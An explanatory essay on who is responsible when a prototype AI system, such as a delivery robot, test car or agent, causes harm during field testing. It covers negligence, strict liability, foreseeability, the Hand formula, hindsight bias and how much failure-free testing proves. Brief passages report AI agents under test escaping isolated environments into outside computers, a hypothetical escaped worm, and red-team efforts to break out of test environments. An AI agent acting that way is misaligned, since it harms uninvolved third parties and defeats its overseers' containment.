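# Developer responsibility for harm caused by a prototype AI system during field testing

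## Prototypes, field tests and the kinds of responsibility

A prototype AI system is one still under development, whose maker does not yet fully know how it can fail. It may be a driverless car, a chatbot, a delivery robot or an AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little human direction. Developers first test such systems where a failure does little harm, such as in a simulator, on a closed track or on a sealed computer network. Most eventually want to test them among people outside the company, where a failure can injure somebody. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In 2026, AI agents under test entered the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

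After an event like that, people mean different things when they ask who is responsible. Some want to know whose act led to the harm, others whom to blame or who will pay. People often also complain that the developer should have kept the system indoors or tested it for longer, which is a claim about what the developer knew and when. Distinguishing these meanings requires separate terms.

### Where a test ends and a release begins

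A field test (or field trial) is a test in which the system can affect people, property or computers outside the developer's control, such as a test car driving on a public road. A braking fault that can make the car dent a barrier on the developer's fenced track can make it hit a cyclist on the street. The road test is still a field test if a person is behind the wheel. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for such trials, classes an autonomous vehicle that a company runs for testing as a test vehicle whether or not someone is aboard to monitor it.

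Developers accept the extra risk of field testing because it reveals things that laboratory tests cannot. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes two uses of field testing: exploratory runs, which reveal unexpected behaviour, and endurance runs, which show how a robot holds up under sustained load. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a model's performance in optimised test conditions and the outcomes it produces with real people. Developers therefore choose to test in the field partly to find behaviour they did not predict, but passers-by have not chosen to accept the risk.

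A chatbot trial with a few hundred invited users is also a field test, though it looks less dangerous. The users have agreed to take part, but the trial can also affect people who haven't, such as a toddler whose father asks the chatbot how much paracetamol to give.

Commercial release means offering the system to the public as a product or service. Developers have considerable freedom in choosing the label, and regulators draw the line in different places. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme, so a car's status depends on its permit. Members of the public may ride in a test car only if the manufacturer takes no money for it. A car with no driver may still be in testing, because under the state's new rules, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters, manufacturers test with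 a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) gives payment less weight, since making a system available on the market covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A company that opens a free "beta" to everyone in Europe may well have released its system, despite the label.

An isolated test is set up so that nothing the system does should reach the outside world. For example, a developer might put an agent on a network with no route to the internet and tell it to break into dummy servers. But the developer may be wrong about the isolation. If a technician has left a route open, or the agent finds one, the servers it attacks may belong to a stranger. The test has then become an unplanned field test. No one has identified who might be exposed or asked for their agreement, and quite possibly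 no one is monitoring the servers under attack.

Two years before the incidents of 2026, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) described a similar hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. To measure a model's abilities, researchers prompt it to write a computer worm, which gets through a hole in the containment and spreads to millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions.

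The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between testing inside and outside the laboratory. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the system is tested "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. An escaped agent is hard to classify because it is outside the laboratory, but nobody sent it there to gather data. A lawyer could argue either that the exemption covers it or that it does not.

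### The people involved

The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the system. Its designers decide how the system works and its testers design and run the tests, though a tester can also be an outside firm under contract. The deployer is whoever puts the system into use where the harm occurs. In a trial this is often the developer, but it may be a hospital or a taxi company. Legal usage varies. In California, "deployment" begins only where the testing programme ends, whereas the European Union counts any person or body using an AI system under its own authority as a deployer, except for private non-professional use.

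A safety operator is a person assigned to watch a prototype during a trial and take over when it fails. The California DMV calls this person an autonomous vehicle test driver, who sits in the driver's seat and must be able to take control immediately. *AVSC Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the industry group Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, uses "fallback test driver" and "safety operator" for the same job. The operator backs up the developer's own safety work and cannot replace it. Guidance on prototype vehicles from the engineering-standards body SAE (2020) assumes that the developer has identified the hazards, and has analysed and tested its measures against them, before an operator goes out on the road.

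Participants, such as the invited users of the chatbot or a passenger in a test car, have agreed to take part in the trial, while bystanders are exposed to it without having agreed. European law gives participants, whom it calls "subjects", a right to hear about the test before they consent to it. A woman who crosses the street in front of a test car is not a subject on a plain reading of the definition, so the consent requirement doesn't protect her. Her protection has to come from the developer's own care or from a regulator.

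### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapted his scheme to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). One of the senses they keep, role-responsibility, is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a job, such as watching the road or reporting faults. Once somebody has been hurt, there are four backward-looking questions to keep separate: who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who is legally liable, and who owes an explanation and repair.

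Porter and colleagues suggest a legal test for causation known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. For example, a braking fault, a wet road and a cyclist at the wrong moment may together suffice for an injury. The fault is a cause because the other conditions would not suffice without it. This is a low bar, so nearly every accident has many causes, and being one of them does not by itself imply blame. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks to perform. But on their account it has no legal or moral duties and can be neither liable nor to blame, since no legal system recognises it as a person and, they argue, it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

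To be blameworthy, a person must also have been able to choose differently, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of the care that people owe one another.

Legal liability means that a court can order somebody to pay, or can punish them. It may fall on a party that did nothing wrong. An employer, for example, is commonly liable for its employees' negligence, which is called vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), which also tries to model responsibility for safety-critical AI, says that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two positions are compatible if the employee's act is the cause and the law then attributes it to the employer.

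The sense of responsibility people most often forget is owing an explanation and repair. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI treats responsibility as a relation, so we have to ask *to whom* someone is responsible. An organisation that exposes strangers to a risk for its own purposes plausibly owes them an explanation of what went wrong and some help in putting it right, even if no court would order either.

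A hypothetical case separates the four kinds of responsibility. A start-up is testing a delivery robot on the pavements of a small town for a supermarket. Dana, a safety operator supplied by an agency, walks behind it with a stop button. A dog runs out, and Dana presses the button, as she was trained to do. The robot locks its wheels halfway across a cycle path, and a cyclist, Mr Osei, falls over it and breaks his wrist. Three weeks earlier, an engineer at the start-up had watched the robot stop in the same way in the company's yard. He saw the danger but closed the report without telling anyone, because the trial was due to begin on the Monday. The supermarket, which knew nothing of this, had put a notice through every door on the route, promising to answer for anything that went wrong.

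Dana caused the injury, because Mr Osei would have ridden past if she had not pressed the button. But the engineer is to blame, not Dana, who had no way of knowing what the button would do on a cycle path. The start-up is the most likely to have to pay, because it employs the engineer, even if its directors did nothing wrong. The supermarket was not careless, and we can assume it was not liable, but it owes Mr Osei an explanation, and probably a replacement bicycle, because it brought the robot to his street and made a promise. The start-up also owes him an explanation.

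If the engineer had seen nothing, and no reasonable test in the yard would have revealed the fault, nobody would be to blame. Dana would still have caused the injury, and the supermarket would still have a promise to keep. Whether anybody had to pay would depend on which rule of liability applied.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries, among them the United States, England and India, the injured person has to establish four things:

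- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, which in American law, as van der Merwe and colleagues describe it, extends to everyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person doing the same work would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
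- Damage: the injured person suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, typically bodily injury or damage to property.

Some scholars count five elements, the UBC Wiki notes, because causation runs two separate ideas together.

The standard of care is objective. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), a developer cannot defend itself by claiming not to have known about a commonly used technique, or by pointing to industry practice if the whole industry is lax. A developer need not adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to establish. Negligence also requires damage, so if the robot narrowly misses Mr Osei, he has no claim in negligence, however reckless the trial was.

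Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. Textbook examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. In the second version of the robot story, where no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the start-up owes Mr Osei nothing in negligence but would have to pay him under strict liability.

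The usual argument for strict liability is that it makes the party who knows most about preventing harm use that knowledge. Choi objects that this works only if the party has the knowledge, and that a developer who does not know how to avoid the harm at reasonable cost just pays a penalty. Developers of prototypes will often be in that position. But a penalty can still give them a reason to wait, and Choi grants that strict liability should remain the preferred policy for critics who worry that AI is not ready for public release.

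### What a developer could have foreseen

Foreseeable harm is a kind of harm that a reasonable developer could have anticipated with what was known before the test. Foreseeability matters to blame, the duty of care and causation. Choi explains that the precise manner of an injury does not matter as long as its general nature should have been foreseen. The start-up had to foresee that a robot halting abruptly on a public path might make somebody fall, but not the particular combination of a dog, a stop button and a bicycle. If the robot's radio had instead interfered with a passer-by's pacemaker, the start-up could argue that this was a different category of risk, and an unexpected category can break the chain of causation.

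Foreseeability is hard to apply to prototypes because their makers know that they will fail but not how. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agentic systems may show emergent behaviours "that are difficult to anticipate prior to deployment". A developer could cite that sentence in court as a defence, while the injured person's lawyer could cite it as proof that the developer had fair warning.

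Choi is more favourable to the injured person. He thinks the developer probably remains responsible "for sending out a volatile system without proper controls", even if the system's behaviour was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the specific harm. This is persuasive for heavy machines moving among people, where the kinds of injury are few and familiar. It is less clearly right for a general-purpose agent with internet access, which could cause many more kinds of harm. Judges also may not follow this reasoning. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and observe that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

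Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. The start-up could foresee that its robot might hurt somebody, but not that it would break Mr Osei's left wrist outside the bakery. If courts take the broad description, nearly every physical injury in a field test becomes foreseeable, and the dispute moves to breach, meaning whether the developer, knowing that the robot would fail somehow, did enough to limit the damage. California's regulators already ask manufacturers a similar question. A manufacturer there has to produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and the California DMV suggests that it describe how its testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". A developer can't write a test for a particular failure that nobody has thought of, but it can keep the robot slow and keep someone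 close to it with a stop button that has been tested on a cycle path.

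## Deciding whether a prototype should leave the laboratory

A developer whose prototype works in the yard can keep the system offline, permanently or until something changes. The developer can also continue testing where nobody outside the company can get hurt, run a restricted trial with two or three robots on a few quiet streets and somebody walking behind each of them, or release the system to the public. These options can be combined, for instance by testing for another month and then trying one street.

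After an injury, people often argue as if the only options had been to release the system or to keep it in. "They should have kept it offline" is a natural thing for an injured cyclist to say, and he may be right. But he is making at least four claims:

1. The developer could have foreseen the harm.
2. Waiting would have prevented it.
3. Waiting would have cost less than the expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.
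4. The developer was able to wait.

Each of these can be false while the others are true.

### Foreseeing the harm and preventing it

Nearly every injury in a field test is foreseeable if described broadly enough, so foreseeability alone cannot show that the developer was wrong to run the trial. Otherwise, no prototype could ever be tested outdoors. The injured person has to point to something more specific, such as the engineer's report that the robot had locked its wheels in the yard. Responsibility depends on how likely and how serious the harm looked, given what the developer knew or should have found out.

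The claim about prevention is harder to establish, because delay alone does not fix a robot's brakes. If the cyclist means that the start-up should have kept the robot offline forever, he would not have been hurt, but he is objecting to the whole project and not to its timing. If he means that the robot should have stayed offline until it was ready, he has to say what the start-up would have done in the meantime and why that would have caught this fault. A developer may reply, as Choi notes, that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury. This is sometimes true, since a fault that shows up only among real cyclists on wet leaves may go undetected through many hours of testing in a yard.

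The cyclist can answer that a different precaution, such as a slower robot or a route with no cycle path, might have spared him even if more testing would not have. This is often correct, but the start-up could have taken either precaution without waiting, so his complaint becomes that it should have run a different trial.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge was partly at fault. On 4 January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines of some moored barges so that they could move another one. The lines gave way and six barges drifted off. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour.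 Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had been ashore since five o'clock the previous afternoon.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

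*B* < *P* × *L*

or in other words, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have averted. Hand did not put any numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and that in the bustle of wartime an owner could expect other people to handle the lines carelessly. The court held only that in these circumstances the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight.

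The judges also asked what the bargee could have prevented by being aboard. They thought the tug's men would have ignored his protests, so his absence had not caused the barges to drift away, and the owner could recover the collision damage in full. But they also thought he would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The same reasoning applies to a robot trial. Suppose the start-up plans 10,000 hours on public pavements and expects the trial to cause 0.1 serious injuries, or one injury for every ten trials like it. It values a serious injury at $2 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. Further testing would cost $150,000 and halve the risk. A remote stop, which lets someone in an office halt the robot, would cost $30,000 and cut the risk by 40%.

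| Precaution | Cost (*B*) | Loss averted if the trial expects 0.1 injuries | Loss averted if it expects 0.5 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | $150,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Remote stop | $30,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |

At the original injury rate, the start-up must fit the remote stop but need not do the testing. The $150,000 cost of testing should be compared with the $100,000 it would save, not with the whole expected loss of $200,000. Once the robot has a remote stop, the case for testing is weaker still, because only $120,000 of expected loss remains and halving it saves $60,000.

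At five times the injury rate, the start-up must both fit the stop and do the testing. With the stop fitted, the expected loss is still $600,000, and testing would cut that by $300,000 at a cost of $150,000.

The start-up is therefore negligent by Hand's test if it runs the original trial without a remote stop, although it has no duty to keep the robot indoors. Its carelessness is omitting the stop, so an injured cyclist would be wrong to complain that it should have tested for longer. He may also have trouble in court, where he has to show that the missing stop more probably than not caused his injury. He cannot show this just by pointing out that a stop prevents 40% of injuries. He would need evidence from his own accident, such as a video of the robot rolling towards him for eight seconds while nobody could halt it.

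The weak point in the calculation is the 0.1. A prototype doesn't have years of service from which to measure an injury rate, so the figure is closer to a guess. Suppose the engineers think there is a nine in ten chance that it is right, and a one in ten chance that they have missed something and the trial will cause 2 injuries. The expected number of injuries is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29, and the expected loss is $580,000. Testing is now worth the money, with or without the stop. A developer that enters only the most likely estimate will therefore protect people too little.

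### Pricing injuries and choosing who bears the risk

Many people object to the $2 million figure because a person's health is not for sale. Copying the figure from court awards would also cause a practical problem, because courts award damages partly for lost earnings. The developer would count a surgeon's broken hand as a greater loss than a pensioner's, and would take less care outside a retirement home than outside a hospital. It should avoid this by using one figure for everybody.

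The broader objection is harder to answer. Defenders of the formula point out that a developer that runs a trial without spending another million dollars on safety has already limited what it will pay to avert an injury, even if nobody wrote the limit down. They add that the formula puts a price on a small chance of harm spread over thousands of strangers, not on an injury to a particular person. This seems right only while the developer doesn't know who is in danger. If the yard tests show that the robot fails to detect wheelchairs, and one wheelchair user lives on the route, the risk falls mostly on that person.

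The formula also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. The start-up saves $150,000 on testing, while the cyclists bear the extra risk and get nothing from the trial unless they order groceries. Phil Koopman, an engineer with some thirty years in self-driving car safety, gives an extreme example in his essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* Imagine that well-off passengers in robotaxis never die, while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people who died on American roads in 2022 were pedestrians, so total deaths would still fall a long way, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

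One answer is that road users already put one another at risk, and most of them benefit from being able to use the roads. This argument is weak for a prototype because the cyclists do not put the start-up's directors at comparable risk. Promising to compensate anyone the robot injures, regardless of fault, would reduce the unfairness, but the cyclists would still not have been asked before the test.

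Koopman proposes setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting only designs that pass them all, rather than adding everything into one number. He borrows this idea, called "satisficing", from Herbert Simon. Under his conditions, a driverless car should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and should not drive in ways that could make a human driver lose their licence. A developer could adopt this approach and use the Hand formula only to choose among trials that pass. But any robot on a pavement adds some risk for the people who walk there, so somebody still has to decide how large an increase is too large, and that decision will be much like putting a price on the risk.

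### When waiting costs lives

In the robot example, waiting costs only money, but delaying driverless cars may also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, made the best-known argument for this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). More than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars can prevent many such deaths, a regulator that holds them back until they are nearly perfect may cause more deaths than it prevents.

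Kalra and Groves built a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies assumptions about when driverless cars arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, how safe ordinary cars become, and how much people drive. The researchers ran the model on 500 scenarios, comparing a policy of allowing driverless cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

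RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer, become about 90% safer by 2035, and take 40 years to account for 80% of the miles Americans drive. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

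Kalra and Groves found that introducing self-driving cars early would save more lives in the short term than waiting, under most scenarios. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best, the totals were about equal, and only if the cars improved rapidly without many of them on the road, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model only works out what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a robotics start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

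This argument is weaker for a prototype, because the lenient policy in the model already requires the cars to be safer than human drivers, and a prototype's developer usually does not know whether its own car is. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method of finding out. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) starts from the same problem of deciding before deployment whether the car will turn out safer than a human driver. If the car is more dangerous, putting it on the road early adds deaths, at least at first.

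The delay in the model is also twenty years long and covers the whole country. The two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. That rate does not apply to a short pause by one company. A company that spends three more months fixing its brakes does not delay every driverless car in America by three months, and it may not delay other companies' cars at all.

A blog post, *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, applies the argument to prototypes, asking whether 100 deaths in testing would be reasonable if deployment then saved a million people. Saving that many people may justify testing on public roads, but developers can still make the tests safer. If a remote stop would have prevented 40 of the 100 deaths at little cost, the lives saved by deployment do not excuse leaving it out.

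Other critics object to counting only total deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports an argument by Lin that a fall in overall deaths may still be unethical if it makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk, for instance if more cyclists die. Koopman asks readers to imagine that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this and thinks they would be right to do so.

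Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) scorns the picture of society pulling a lever and letting one person die to save five. It calls the choice false partly because there are other ways to save the five. Koopman mentions safer roads, as well as public transport, which would still be safer per passenger-mile than driverless cars that only matched human drivers.

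Kalra and Koopman partly agree. Kalra thinks that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and that the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. Koopman agrees that once a car causes no more harm overall than human drivers, there is no reason to delay its release just to reduce that harm further. They disagree about what else the car must achieve first.

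None of this does much to justify testing the delivery robot outside the laboratory, because vans can deliver the groceries and no one will die without the robot. Choi (2024) similarly argues in *AI Malpractice* that society does not yet depend on AI in general, so having too little of it is less worrying than having too few doctors. For now, he favours strict liability. He also quotes the opposing view from a 2020 White House report, which warned that avoiding AI for fear of harm could be just as problematic. That may be true of a system that spots tumours. The developer has to show how its own system would benefit people, and how much of that benefit would be lost through delay.

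### Competitive pressure as an excuse

A developer that concedes everything else may still say that it had no real choice, because a rival was about to launch or its money was about to run out. Usually the developer could have waited, but at a high cost, which belongs in *B*. That cost is easy to overstate. If the start-up loses the supermarket contract to a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the start-up loses, so the delay costs society far less than it costs the start-up. If the start-up could count its private loss in full, developers in more competitive markets would owe bystanders less care, which can't be right.

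Another version of the excuse is that everybody in the industry tests this way. Against that argument, the Second Circuit cited an 1843 case about a schooner that broke loose in a gale in Provincetown Harbor and ran into another ship. The judge held the schooner's owners liable because they had left nobody on board, although that was the custom of the harbor. Hand did not dismiss custom altogether, and left open whether it should decide if a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers by customary practice, as they judge doctors, since methods are still changing quickly. The excuse would then carry more weight, except for practices that are obviously unacceptable.

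The best excuse based on competition is that a more careless company would have gone first. The developer can then claim that waiting would have caused more harm, and not just lower profits. But the excuse works only if the rival was about to run a more dangerous trial and the developer's own trial would have stopped it. Most of the time it would not have. If both companies were testing pavement robots, for example, the town would have had robots from both. A developer that feared a careless rival could also have warned the regulator, and if it never tried, the excuse looks like an afterthought.

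Pressure partly excuses individuals. An engineer whose manager threatens to sack her if the trial is delayed past Monday has less freedom than the manager, so she deserves less blame for keeping quiet about a risk. That blame shifts to the manager or to the directors who set the date.

### Judging the decision after the harm

The question of whether a developer should have waited usually comes up only after somebody has been hurt, when people find it hard to imagine not knowing the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured this effect with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Keeping an operator at the bridge through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million in damage. By the Hand formula, the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance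 of a flood is above 10%, and the recording gave the students that threshold.

One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 24% would have hired the operator. A second group heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and the river had flooded a bakery. The students had to judge the city using only what it could have known beforehand, and 57.7% found it liable for not hiring the operator. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56.0% found the city liable.

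Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without jury deliberation or an instruction about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also found that, among students who reached the same decision, estimates of the flood's probability hardly differed between the groups, so some may have decided on liability first and then picked a number to match. That would be closer to what *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls outcome bias, the assumption that people who cause accidents must have been careless. Legal training does not seem to prevent the problem. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a later experiment with 84 German judges, whose judgments of negligence also shifted when they knew the outcome.

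This does not prove that the planning group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, and a developer eager to start field testing could easily make that mistake.

It can also be reasonable to think worse of a developer after an accident. Suppose that one start-up in ten is so careless that its trial has a 50% chance of injuring somebody, while for the others the chance is 5%. Among start-ups whose trials do injure somebody, a little over half are careless. Someone who knows only the outcome should therefore become much more suspicious of the developer. But this suspicion is only a reason to investigate, and the investigation should rely on the test results, hazard reports and risk estimates that the developer wrote before the trial. If the developer kept no such records, it is at fault for leaving people with only the outcome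 to judge it by.

Sometimes an investigation would find no difference in conduct between a developer whose trial hurt someone and one whose trial did not. Suppose two start-ups run the same trial in similar towns, with the same robot and the same test results, and both leave out the remote stop to save $30,000. In each town the robot locks its wheels across a cycle path. In the first, nobody is coming, and an engineer logs the fault. In the second, a cyclist breaks his hip, and newspapers call the company reckless. Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge people differently because of things they did not control.

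The two start-ups seem equally to blame, although some people blame the second more because it has injured a man. The directors of both companies made the same choice for the same reasons, and an empty cycle path does not seem to make the first company's choice any better. Only the second, however, seems to owe somebody compensation and an apology. The law largely follows this division because negligence requires damage.

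This fails to discourage most carelessness. With 0.1 expected injuries per trial, about nine in ten start-ups that leave out the stop will hurt nobody, and they may conclude that they never needed one. The first start-up should treat the line in its log as seriously as it would if the cyclist had been there.

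## How much testing is enough before people are exposed

Suppose the start-up with the delivery robot tests for longer before trying it on a street. The start-up has to choose which tests to run and when to stop. If it spends another month in the yard, the engineers will learn less from each extra hour than from the one before, and some faults will never appear there.

### Looking for faults

Testers first list hazards so they know what to look for. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. Somebody who had walked the delivery route might have asked where the robot would be standing when Dana pressed the stop button. The analysis takes a few days and can reveal a danger before the robot is built. It does not measure how often a failure will happen, and it misses any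 hazard that nobody in the room thinks of.

Simulation lets the developer run the robot's software through a million virtual crossings overnight, including scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. It is good at finding bad decisions, but it cannot reveal problems caused by anything the programmers left out of the virtual world. If the simulated pavements are always dry, for example, the tests won't show whether the robot skids on wet ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* about mathematical proofs that software is correct. Such proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

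In a scenario test, the testers stage a situation with the real machine, for instance by pulling a dummy cyclist across the yard on a rope. This tests the machine's actual brakes on the actual ground, including any fallen leaves. But it covers only the situations the testers chose, and engineers who know the scenarios can tune the robot to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. The developer should therefore keep some scenarios secret from the people who write the software.

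Red teaming means asking people to make the system fail. One successful attack proves that a fault exists, and a good attacker may need only an afternoon. But attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so their results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. If they find nothing, they may have lacked skill or time. The attackers can also be AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of the company's strongest models to break out of its own test environments.

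Engineers can learn more from stress testing a bridge than from stress testing software. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold twenty, so a harsh test gives confidence about normal use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress, so they regard stress testing of software mainly as a help in debugging.

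### What a clean record proves

Say the robot has now spent 3,000 hours in the yard without once driving at a person. Assume that it has the same chance *p* of failing in every hour, and that the hours are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one hour is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable, statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

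(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot runs for *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. The robot may fail much less often than that, but 3,000 hours of testing is not enough to establish it. Another 3,000 hours without a failure would halve the bound to one failure per 2,000 hours.

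The start-up plans a 10,000-hour trial and expects it to cause 0.1 serious injuries. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the trial would produce ten failures. If each seriously injured someone, the trial would do a hundred times as much harm as the start-up expects. 3,000 hours of testing without a failure cannot rule this out. To rule it out by failure-free testing alone, the start-up would need 300,000 hours, or about 34 robots running day and night for a year.

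Shortening the trial would be easier. With the same upper bound on the failure rate, a 300-hour trial would produce at most 0.3 failures on average, and the start-up could then increase exposure step by step.

The 95% means that a robot whose failure rate equals the bound would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. If twenty start-ups each tested a robot that bad, we should expect one of them to see no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the tested robot is better than the bound.

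A developer about to start a trial probably cares more about whether the robot will fail during it. Littlewood and Strigini answer this question with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as an observer's strength of belief. For somebody who starts with no knowledge of the system at all, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ clean ones is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 3,000 clean hours, the robot has an even chance of another 3,000. Its chance of completing the whole trial cleanly is 3,000/13,000, or about 23%. The start-up knows more about its robot than these figures assume, so it may reasonably be more hopeful, but its extra confidence has to come from something other than the clean record.

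If the robot fails once during the tests, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the start-up needs roughly 4,700 hours in total to make its original claim. It must not discard the earlier hours and count again from zero, because even a very unreliable robot will eventually run for 3,000 hours without failing if the testers keep restarting the count. The hours also have to be reasonably independent, and 3,000 hours around one yard with the same three bins may be closer to one ten-minute test repeated 18,000 times.

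The rule applies to conversations or agent runs as well as hours. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer on problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. For example, a chatbot that gives a dangerous paracetamol dose in one conversation out of 10,000 would have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without doing so. Over a million conversations with the public, it would give about a hundred dangerous answers.

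### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Driverless cars need a much lower failure rate than a pavement robot. In 2013, people died on American roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. Their formula is the one above, solved for *n*:

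*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour, all day and every day, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

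This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars are better than human drivers if they are in fact 20% better. All figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
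|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

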